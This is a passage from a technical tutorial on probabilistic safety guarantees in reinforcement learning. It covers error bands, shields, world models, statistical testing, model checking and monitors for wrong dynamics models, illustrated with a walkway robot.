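The first term can grow with every step. If the band fails with probability 0.02 per step, the union bound gives 0.40 after 20 steps. Staying within the walkway's limit of 0.07 over 20 steps would require a failure probability of at most 0.0035 per step. With a band that holds for a whole run at once, the failure probabilities don't have to be added up across steps.

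The second term is zero if the band covers the robot's actual position and the controller keeps the whole band clear of forbidden states. Some bands cover only the average next position, so a random disturbance can push the robot into a forbidden state even when the band is correct.

### Gaussian processes for partly known dynamics

Designers often know a machine's equations roughly but not exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the next state is

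$$x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t$$

where f* is unknown and w is random noise with a normal distribution. The designer supplies an approximate version of f*, for example from a simulator, and a bound B on how large and irregular the error in it can be. A Gaussian process then learns the error from data. For every state and action it gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and large elsewhere. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function satisfies

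$$|\mu_n(x,a) - f^*(x,a)| \;\le\; \beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,a)$$

for every state, every action and every training episode n. The multiplier β is larger than an ordinary confidence interval would need, because the band has to hold everywhere at once. In return, the designer counts the failure probability δ only once, however long the robot runs.

This band is for f*, the average next state, and does not include the noise. For example, if the prediction is 0.30 metres from the edge, with σ = 0.03 and β = 5, and the band contains f*, then the average next position is at least 0.30 − 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 metres from the edge. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 metres, a fall requires a disturbance of at least three standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.0013. Over twenty such steps, the total risk is at most 0.027. Adding δ = 0.03 gives an overall bound of 0.057, which is within the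 limit. As with count-based intervals, though, a wrong band stays wrong on later runs until new data correct it.

To find a safe policy, the learner would have to consider the worst function anywhere inside the band, and that calculation is intractable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with a finite number of random functions:

1. Before training, the program draws M functions from the Gaussian process, each a possible version of the dynamics.
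2. After each episode it updates the band and moves any part of a sampled function that lies outside the band to the nearest edge.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost meets the limit, minus a safety margin, under all M functions.
4. It also requires the policy to pass through states where the predictions are still uncertain, so that each run yields useful data. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, exploration ends.

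If M is large enough, at least one sampled function is very close to the real dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ, and the margin covers the remaining difference. Then every policy the program executes meets the cost limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The limit applies to expected total cost, which bounds the risk if each step in a forbidden state costs 1. The guarantee requires at least one policy that is safe under all dynamics the designer initially considers possible.

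This can require a very large number of functions. For four state variables, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives nearly 200 million, even without the term for how close the best sample must be. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that the bound can be large and reports that far fewer samples produced safe policies in practice. However, the proven guarantee does not cover experiments that use fewer samples than the bound requires.

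In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method met its constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that used only the average prediction violated the constraint in both tasks. That version is the continuous counterpart of the shield based on best-guess probabilities, which also allowed too much risk.

A third test used a real remote-controlled car that acted 60 times a second and had to drive round a pile of tyres. Its observations had 45 dimensions because they included five past measurements to compensate for delays. The researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to make the same prediction, and first trained it on recorded drives. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed safe throughout training, while a version that used the ensemble's average had worse collisions.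 The result is encouraging but does not guarantee safety, because there were only three repetitions and the proof does not cover neural networks.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses a Gaussian process to check individual actions against a risk budget for each step. The learner also trains on runs simulated with the same Gaussian process to improve its reward. The algorithm starts with random experience, which has to be collected before there is a usable model to protect the machine.

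### Conformal prediction: error bands from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to put an error band around each prediction, without the assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are that a Gaussian process needs. If a designer compares 99 predictions with what actually happened and sorts the errors by size, the error in a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the order. With probability at least 0.9, it is therefore no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. This works for any prediction method, though a poor one gets a wide band. Because the recorded errors include the effects of noise, the band covers the actual next state with the same probability.

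Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, turn such bands into a lower bound on the probability of a safe run:

1. They train a neural network to predict one step ahead and apply it repeatedly to predict K steps from the starting state.
2. They run the finished policy 1,000 times and record the prediction error at each step.
3. They set the bands so that, with probability at least 1 − α, all K of them hold on the same run.
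4. For N new starting states, they check whether the bands around the predicted path avoid every forbidden state. If |V| is the number that pass, the safety probability is at least

$$\left(\frac{|V|}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

The square root allows for the limited number of starting states, and δ is the chance that this allowance is too small.

Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the formula gives only 0.83, so these settings could never certify the walkway's limit of 0.07. With α = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the formula could give as much as 0.935, which would be enough. But a smaller α widens the bands, so fewer starting states pass.

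The designer can make the bands hold at all steps simultaneously in two ways. One is to divide α equally among the steps and use the union bound. With α = 0.1 and 50 steps, each band may fail with probability 0.002, so with 1,000 recorded runs the designer can discard only the largest error at each step. With α = 0.02, the designer would need at least 2,499 runs. The other is to score each run by its largest weighted error across the steps and compute the bands from those scores. This method is usually less conservative, but in most of the experiments the two gave nearly the same result.

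The theorem also requires the bands to hold with probability 1 − α from every starting state, whereas conformal prediction normally guarantees this only on average over starting states. Suppose half of the starting states pass and the bands fail on 10 per cent of all runs. Ignoring the sampling terms, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. But all the failures might occur on runs from the half that passed, and then only 0.40 of runs would be provably safe. The gap is small if nearly all starting states pass.

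Ma and colleagues also trained policies to keep the bands narrow and away from danger, and tested them on seven control tasks. When balancing a pole on a cart, none of five other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. The new policy's guaranteed probability of staying safe remained high for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. In two drone tasks, two of the other methods also had strong guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still. The new policies seldom violated the constraints over periods much longer than the bound covers, though only measurements support this. The guarantee covers only the finished policy, not training, when the method acts at random and then with unfinished policies.

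### Adjusting the band when the dynamics change

Old errors are a poor guide if the floor has since become slippery. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) consider robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties change between episodes without the learner observing them. They first train a set of neural networks g₁, …, g_k on recorded runs. The prediction is a weighted sum of their outputs:

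$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

While the robot moves, the program fits the weights b to the robot's recent steps. It only has to solve a small least-squares problem, so the prediction can adapt without retraining the networks.

The shield does nothing while the robot is far enough from every obstacle. When the robot is closer, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each and subtracts an error margin from the predicted distance to the obstacles. It picks at random from the safest actions whose remaining distance is still positive. If there are none, it takes the action with the largest remaining distance. The margin is set by adaptive conformal prediction, which widens or narrows it as new errors arrive, aiming for a failure rate of 2 per cent. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors grow with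 each further step.

The theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

$$\delta + \bar\varepsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where δ is the failure rate of the band and ε̄ reflects how often the shield cannot find a safe action. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0, this permits an average of 20 unsafe steps in 1,000, though the actual number should be lower, since many failures of the band happen where there is nothing to hit. Like other limits on the average step, it is much weaker than the same limit on a whole run.

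Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training penalty for unsafe actions and tested two simulated robots on four tasks. They trained the robots with physical parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with more obstacles and with values as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5. The combination kept violations low and still earned good rewards without being given the true parameters, which the six comparison methods received. The robots came close enough to danger to trigger the full check on 7 to 29 per cent of steps, and the method increased the computing time per episode by 5 to 45 per cent. It also needs suitable recorded data before it can start.

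### From a bound to an estimate

Each of these bands includes a margin for error, which often makes the resulting controller too cautious. A single estimate of the risk avoids this and may be more accurate on average, but the designer no longer knows whether it is too high or too low.

As with best-guess transition probabilities, a shield will then tend to allow the actions whose risk it underestimates, especially if there are many to choose from. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.08, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each action has a 31 per cent chance of appearing to meet a limit of 0.07, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 97 per cent. A small average error therefore doesn't show that a controller using the estimates will be safe. The designer can subtract a margin from the limit, but has no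 principled way to choose the size of the margin without a bound on the error.

### An equation for the long-term risk

If the designer knows both the dynamics and the noise, the risk in a continuous system satisfies an equation much like the one for a table. The probability of staying safe now must equal the average probability of staying safe a moment later. Let Ψ(τ, x) be the probability of staying safe for a further time τ from position x, under a fixed policy. If f is the robot's average speed and σ the strength of the noise, shrinking the time step to zero gives

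$$\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial \tau} = f\,\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 \Psi}{\partial x^2}$$

With no time left, Ψ is 1 everywhere on the walkway. At the edge it is always 0.

For example, a robot might start 0.30 metres from the edge and drift at random, with no average motion and noise of 0.05 metres per square root of a second. If the other edge is far away, solving the equation gives a risk of 0.007 over 5 seconds and 0.18 over 20. Very few 5-second runs would end in a fall, and extending their failure rate to 20 seconds would badly underestimate the risk.

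In systems with many dimensions, solving such equations on a grid takes too much computation. Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, approximate the solution for the safest possible policy with a neural network:

1. They add the remaining time to the state and give a reward of 1 if the system is still safe when the time runs out. The expected undiscounted return is then the safety probability.
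2. A deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, learns from simulated runs.
3. At randomly chosen states, the program computes how far the network's output departs from the equation and from the known values at the boundary.
4. Training reduces the weighted sum of all three errors:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{equation}} + \mu\,L_{\text{boundary}}$$

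The third step doesn't require visiting the chosen states, so the network can learn the risk of dangerous ones without any accidents. But it requires an exact model of the dynamics and noise. If the designer's equation is wrong, training moves the network's risk estimates towards the wrong values.

Hoshino and Nakahira tested this on a small system with two state variables and five possible actions. They estimated the safety probability over a period of 2.0 after training on runs of only 1.5 or 1.0. The shorter runs included fewer unsafe events, but the estimates remained accurate when training used the equation. Without it, accuracy fell as the runs became shorter. An ordinary deep Q-network often failed to find a safe policy because it received only a single 0 or 1 at the end of each run. Giving the equation too much weight made training unstable.

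The reported accuracy is the average squared error at 100 points, compared with direct simulation, so the result is an estimate in the sense described above. The average error can be small even when the error is large near the edge, where accuracy matters most. The experiment had only two variables, which a conventional grid could also have handled, so it doesn't show how well the method works when a grid is impossible.

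*Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (2024) applies the method to a harder control problem, a car that slides sideways through a turn. It trains the same kind of network on a slightly smaller safe region, because the safety probability jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary when no time remains. Using the smaller region smooths out this jump but slightly underestimates safety. *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) also combines a physical model with data, and estimates both the risk and its gradient, which is how the risk changes with the state. A controller can use the gradient to find the smallest change to a planned action that makes it safe enough. According to the paper, most controllers of this kind need accurate estimates of the risk or its gradient to perform well, but these are hard to obtain.

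### Simulated futures in a learned world model

A robot that has only camera images has no equations to start from, so the deep-learning version of *RECREG* uses DreamerV3. This reinforcement learning program compresses what it has observed into a short list of numbers and learns a world model, which predicts how those numbers will change. *RECREG* adds an output that predicts whether the safety rule is broken. Because the numbers also summarise the past, the program can learn rules about sequences of events without listing every combination of image and automaton state.

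To check an action against the step's risk budget, the program simulates several futures that begin with that action and then follow the backup policy. It estimates the risk as the fraction of those futures that include a violation.

One of the estimate's two sources of error is that the program simulates only a limited number of futures. By *RECREG*'s formula, it would have to simulate about 74,000 before every action to estimate the share that reach a forbidden state to within 0.005 with 95 per cent confidence. With fewer than 100 simulated futures and a risk budget of 0.01, a single predicted violation blocks the action.

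The other source of error is the world model itself, and more simulation does not reduce it. As with probabilities estimated from counts, one-step errors can add up, so an error of 0.001 per step could change the estimated risk by 0.03 over 30 steps, three times the budget of 0.01. The safety guarantee applies to the real system only if the world model is accurate enough, which the method does not establish. A conformal band would at least be based on measured errors, but here all the simulated futures share the world model's mistakes. If its training data lacks a certain danger, every simulated future may look safe.

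*RECREG* tested this version on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. The first rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. The second gave it 30 steps to surface after picking up a diver. The program looked 30 steps ahead for the first rule and 50 for the second. Over five repetitions, it had a low violation rate and earned more reward under both rules than either an earlier shield that also simulates futures or DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty. The second rule is the more informative test, because following the first is largely the same as playing well, and DreamerV3 had few violations of it even without a safety constraint.

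The experiment did not limit the risk of a whole game. An episode can last 27,000 steps, so per-step budgets of 0.01 can add up to 270, far above the maximum probability of 1. Dividing a total limit of 0.07 equally would leave about 0.0000026 per step, which is far too small to check with any practical number of simulated futures. The budget therefore sets how cautious the shield is, and the violation rate has to be measured.

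*RECREG* also tested its method on three navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, using images from a camera on the front of the vehicle. It reports good rewards and fewer violations than similar methods based on DreamerV3. In both benchmarks, the world model learned to predict violations from the program's own experience, so the program began with little protection against dangers it had not yet encountered.

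## Checking that the limit holds in the real system

The calculations so far give the risk in a model. Somebody who must approve the walkway robot needs to know its risk on the real walkway. If the manufacturer claims that the risk is at most 0.07, the person judging the claim can ask five questions, in this order:

1. Which event? The claim needs a list of forbidden states, and the figure must be the probability of reaching one. A count of how often the robot is in danger is a different quantity.
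2. Which horizon? A limit over ten steps doesn't cover a crossing that takes longer.
3. Per run, or over all of training? At 0.07 per run, the robot may fall about seven times in 100 training runs.
4. Which model? The transition probabilities may be known, estimated with a stated confidence, or learned without any bound on the error.
5. Who checked it, and did they check the policy that will actually run?

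The first three questions settle what the figure means, so there is little point in checking it until they are answered. For the last, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* assigns the checking to a verification team. In its example, the team tests a vehicle in 500 trials from random starting points and 250 more starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle. The team then analyses a simplified model of the vehicle with PRISM. Among other properties, it computes how often the vehicle is in an unsafe zone, which could be mistaken for the risk.

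### How a model error spreads

A model may be slightly wrong at every step, and these errors can add up. The usual measure of a one-step error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probability of any set of next states under the model and its probability in the real system. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of individual next states. Some papers give the whole sum, called the L1 distance, but the formula below uses half of it.

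If the distance is at most e at every step, the real risk and the model's risk over H steps satisfy

$$|\rho_{\text{real}} - \rho_{\text{model}}| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H \;\le\; eH$$

The proof follows from an argument by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, who study how model errors affect expected reward. Applied to risk, it goes as follows:

1. Let every run stay in the first forbidden state it reaches. The risk over H steps is then the probability of being in a forbidden state after step H.
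2. Both systems start in the same state, so at first their distributions overlap completely.
3. Two distributions at distance e have an overlap of 1 − e. Each step therefore preserves at least that fraction of the previous overlap, which leaves at least (1 − e)^H after H steps.
4. The two risks can differ only by the part that does not overlap.

An error of 0.001 per step over 50 steps can thus add 0.049 to the risk, or 0.05 by the simpler formula. A policy with a calculated risk of 0.03 might have a true risk of 0.08. Over 2,000 steps, the simpler formula gives 2, which is useless as a bound on a probability, while the exact one gives 0.86.

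Tightening the exact bound requires knowing more about the error. Lobel and Parr show this with a model in which the system never leaves its first state, although the real system leaves with probability e at each step. If leaving means falling, the risk is 0 in the model and exactly 1 − (1 − e)^H in reality. Most errors do less harm, because they partly cancel or only move probability between harmless states.

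Older proofs derive linear bounds in other ways. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014) replaces one model's probabilities with the other's, one step at a time, and adds up the changes. *State-Based Confidence Bounds for Data-Driven Stochastic Reachability Using Hilbert Space Embeddings* (2020) computes the safety probability backwards from the last step, and an error of at most B per step becomes at most NB after N steps.

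On the walkway, suppose the fast action really has a fall probability of 0.08, while the model still has 0.05. The total variation distance is 0.03. A robot that moves fast in cell 1 and slowly in cell 2 makes only one fast move, so its risk can rise by at most 0.03. The actual figure is

$$0.08 + 0.92 \times \tfrac{1}{60} \approx 0.095$$

The model gives a risk of 0.066, which is below the limit of 0.07. The shield compares the limit with this stored figure, so it approves the fast action on every run and does not detect the problem. The policy stays within the limit only if the real fall probability of the fast action is at most 0.054.

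### Testing by runs

Test runs on the real machine give a bound on the risk that doesn't depend on the model. The calculation is the same as for the 20 fast moves without a fall. If the risk were 0.01, the probability of 299 independent runs without a failure would be 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 0.05, so 299 such runs support a risk below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed at this confidence level is 3 divided by the limit.

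| Risk to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 42 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester must choose a row and a column before the test starts. If the tester plans 299 runs, sees a failure and then extends the test to 473, the robot has had two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95 per cent.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass, even for a robot that meets the limit. A robot with a risk of 0.005, half the limit of 0.01, gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. Testing takes many more runs when the risk is close to the limit. Showing that the walkway policy's risk of 0.066 is below 0.07 would take roughly 10,000 crossings, with more than 600 falls.

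The result applies only to the policy and conditions tested. In the vehicle example, 500 collision-free trials would support a collision risk below 0.006 from random starting points, but not from points close to an obstacle. Simulator runs don't help detect a wrong model if the simulator uses the same wrong probabilities. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), consider testing alone intractable for systems in open environments, such as self-driving cars.

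### Why an average over training seeds is not enough

Reinforcement learning researchers usually train several policies, each with a different random seed, and report the average result. This measures how reliably the training method works. But a user deploys only one of those policies, and its risk may be far from the average.

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained ten policies on one grid task, retrained them on another with a standard method called EWC, and measured how often they were still safe on the first. The average safety rate was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Rates between 0 and 1 can vary that much around 0.60 only if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. The figures fit six policies that were always safe and four that never were, so there may have been no policy that was safe on 60 per cent of its runs.

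A tester also cannot treat 100 clean runs from each of ten policies as 1,000 clean runs from one policy. Choosing the policy with the best record is even more misleading. If all ten have a risk of 0.02, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one completes its 100 runs without a failure. The tester should pick a policy first and then test it on new runs.

### Checking a trained policy against the model

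Testing is impractical for very small risks, but a model checker can calculate them. Once training is over, the policy fixes the probability of every action, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The model checker then calculates the risk of this policy instead of the minimum risk.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Gross and Spieker build a Markov chain from the initial state. They get the action probabilities from the neural network and add only the states that the policy can reach. The model checker Storm then analyses the chain. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the program only queries it. In a simplified version of the game Freeway, the chain had 496 states, and the policy got a chicken across the road with probability 0.7.

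Their results for another game, Crazy Climber, show why the checker must use the policy exactly as it will run. The trained policy chooses its actions at random, with some more likely than others. An earlier method simplified such policies by always taking the most likely action, which gave a collision probability of 0, but the real policy's collision probability was 1. Checking the real policy took 22 minutes, compared with two and a half for the simplified one.

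Storm is still used for such checks. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) explains how a checker can build only the parts of the chain that matter for the question, but the method requires discrete states and a policy without memory. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) covers policies with memory. It samples the memory contents that occur under the policy and estimates the probability of undesired behaviour with a statistical bound on the error.

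Continuous states require another approach, because a robot can start from infinitely many positions. An early solution is MOSAIC, which Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2020. They assume that the physical dynamics are known and deterministic, and that chance enters only through faults in carrying out an action. The algorithm works with boxes, each covering a range of values for every state variable:

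1. It splits each box until the neural network chooses the same action everywhere in a part, or until the parts reach a minimum size.
2. For each part and each possible fault, it computes a new box that contains every state the system could reach next.
3. It treats the boxes as the states of an MDP. Where a box has several parts, the MDP has a choice between them.
4. A model checker computes the highest failure probability over all choices. The real state lies in one of the parts, so its risk can't be higher.

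If the bound is too loose, the program splits the starting boxes further and repeats the calculation. Bacci and Parker tested this on a network that balances a pendulum, where each action had a 0.2 probability of being executed twice by mistake. Fifty refinements lowered the bounds in many regions and increased the model from about 160,000 states to about 225,000. The bound was zero for some starting positions. The whole calculation took about 50 minutes but covered only seven steps, while training episodes could last 1,000.

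Bayesian model checking replaces the calculation with simulated runs. The checker in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) starts by treating every probability of a safe run as equally likely. After s safe and v unsafe runs, the distribution for this probability is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1. The share of the distribution above the required probability is the confidence that the policy is safe enough. The checker accepts the policy when this confidence reaches a chosen level, such as 0.98, and rejects it when the confidence falls to 0.02.

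In Belzner and Wirsing's main experiment, an agent had to follow a randomly moving particle for 50 steps without coming too close to it more often than allowed. They required a run to be safe with probability 0.85, at a confidence of 0.98. The learner used the same kind of confidence during training, working only on reducing violations until it was high enough and then giving reward more and more weight. Training lasted 60,000 episodes, and after every 1,000 they checked the current policy with up to 1,000 runs. The confidence rose during training, but the learner still sometimes produced policies that violated the requirement.

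The 0.98 is correct on average over many policies if their safety probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the initial belief assumes. It does not limit the error for an individual policy. The checker accepts a policy after 24 runs without a failure, or after 36 runs with one failure. A policy with a true safety probability of 0.849, just below the requirement, passes in one of these two ways about 3 per cent of the time, and it has further chances to pass if the test continues.

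*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the most mature tools still examine single decisions. They can prove, for example, that a network never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if the sensor readings are slightly off. Such a proof doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because a policy may pass the check at every step and still reach a forbidden state after many steps. Checks of whole runs have no standard benchmarks yet, and the survey lists model errors and rare events among the open problems.

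### Watching for a wrong model

None of these checks can rule out a wrong model, so a controller can also compare the model with what happens while the machine runs. Fulton and Platzer's method does this with two monitors, both derived from a computer-checked safety proof. The controller monitor lists the actions that the proof allows in the current state. The model monitor tests whether the last transition was possible under the model. If it was, the learner may choose only from the allowed actions. Otherwise, it may take any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to forbid any.

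They proved that the learner stays safe, during training and afterwards, if the model covers everything the real system can do under the allowed actions. They tested this on a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored policy crashed from none of 12,848 starting states, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492. But the monitored car lost the leading car from 12,375 of those states, so it wasn't much use. They then added a fault that the model didn't include, which shifted the car's relative position on 5 per cent of steps, and the monitored policy crashed from five starting states. In a separate comparison with the fault on half of all steps, it crashed from 41 states, or from 34 if the learner also earned reward for returning to states that fit the model.

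The model monitor can report a violation only after it has happened, and at that point the learner loses its protection. The monitor also checks only whether a transition is possible. A fall after a fast move is possible in the walkway model, so the monitor would never detect that the fall probability is 0.08 instead of 0.05. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) adds a safety budget to a proof-based shield and guarantees a safe run with probability at least 1 − ε, but again only if the real system satisfies the proof's assumptions.

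To detect wrong probabilities, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, use a statistical monitor that bets against the model. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step, on terms that would give it no expected gain if the model were right. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α. If the model is right, the chance of an alarm is at most α, however long the machine runs. Unlike the Bayesian checker, the monitor can therefore check the data after every step without weakening its guarantee.

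On the walkway, the monitor could multiply its wealth by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 after each fall and by 0.92/0.95 ≈ 0.968 after each fast move without one. If the true fall probability is 0.08, its wealth grows by about 0.8 per cent per move in the long run. With α = 0.05, its wealth has to reach 20, which takes about 370 fast moves and about 30 falls. It would take longer if the monitor had to learn the error in the model instead of being given it in advance.

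Frequent, harmless events give an earlier warning than accidents. Kurečka and colleagues simulated a walk along a line of 13 cells. In the model, each move had a 0.65 to 0.85 chance of going the intended way. In the simulation, a wind from the left made the true chance 0.95 for moves to the right and 0.55 for moves to the left. The agent tried to go left 90 per cent of the time.

| Monitor | Average number of steps before the alarm |
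|---|---|
| Knows the real probabilities | 130 |
| Learns one bet for all cells from the coordinates | 350 |
| Uses only how likely the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| Learns every transition separately | 2,100 |

The third monitor can also miss the error completely. If the agent goes left and right equally often, the wind makes the intended move more likely on half the steps and less likely on the other half, so the predictions look correct overall. A designer therefore has to consider which errors are plausible before choosing what the monitor measures.

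An alarm does not stop the robot. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that protection at run time also needs a trusted backup controller and a rule for switching to it. On the walkway, a reasonable rule would be that after an alarm the robot moves only slowly until somebody has measured the fall probabilities again.

### Updating a policy after deployment

Retraining produces a new policy, so test runs of the old policy no longer count as evidence about the new one. A shield that works with any learner still protects the machine after retraining, provided the shield's model is still accurate. Without a shield, the owner would normally have to repeat the tests after each update.

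SafeAdapt, which Anisimov and colleagues published in April 2026, restricts the updates instead. It starts from a network that is safe on its original task and a function that marks as unsafe any action that could lead directly into a forbidden state.

1. The program lists all states in which at least one action is unsafe.
2. It computes a range for every weight of the network, such that any combination of weights within these ranges chooses a safe action in all the listed states.
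3. After each training step on the new task, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest end.

For the second step, the program needs a condition that it can check for whole ranges of weights. If k actions are safe in a state and their probabilities add up to more than k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1), and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/(k + 1). The most likely action is then safe, and SafeAdapt assumes that the deployed policy always takes the most likely action.

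In the grid experiment with the ten policies, SafeAdapt kept all of them safe on the first task, while ordinary retraining kept only 10% of runs safe on average. All the methods learned the second task perfectly. In a larger grid, SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the others on the new task.

The guarantee covers only the original task. It also requires a finite number of states and at least one safe action in each, so it doesn't apply to the walkway, where both actions can end in a fall. If the owner retrains the robot because its wheels have worn down, the original task has changed and the guarantee no longer covers it.

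### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing forbidden states | People report accidents on runs that the log counts as safe | Compare accident reports with the list of forbidden states |
| Unseen variables | Falls cluster under certain conditions, although the overall rate matches the model | Compare test results across conditions |
| Drifting dynamics | Falls or slips become more frequent, or a monitor raises an alarm | Switch to the backup and measure again |
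| Unsound simplification | The full model or the real machine has a higher risk than the simplified model | Require a proof that the simplification cannot lower the risk |
| Early-stopped computation | The calculated risk rises when the program runs longer | Require an upper bound |
| Shield removed after training | Failures jump when the policy first runs alone | Test the complete system that will be in use |

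The first failure is the hardest to find with the methods in this section, because they all use the same list of forbidden states. If a robot knocks visitors off the walkway and the list doesn't forbid this, every calculation and test run will count the crossing as safe.

A model can give the correct average fall probability and still omit a variable that affects the risk. Suppose the walkway is wet on one day in five, and the fast action has a fall probability of 0.17 on wet days and 0.02 on dry ones. The average is 0.05, as in the model. A robot that moves fast in cell 1 and slowly in cell 2 has an average risk of 0.066, but its risk on a wet day is 0.18. A tester who works only in dry weather would find the robot safer than claimed.

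A simplification is acceptable if the designer adds its possible error to the risk. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) gives the error for replacing two continuous variables with a grid. Over N steps it is at most

$$N\,(H_1\Delta_1 + H_2\Delta_2)$$

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the widths of the cells and H₁ and H₂ measure how quickly the transition probabilities change with each variable. Halving both widths halves the error but requires four times as many cells.

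Stopping value iteration early makes the risk look too low, as in the example by Quatmann and Katoen.

A shielded learner may have a perfect record and still propose the actions that the shield replaced, so removing the shield can raise the risk. Anisimov and colleagues warn that a shield can hide the loss of safe behaviour. On the walkway, a robot that always proposes the fast action has a risk of 0.066 if a shield blocks that action in cell 2, and 0.0975 without the shield.
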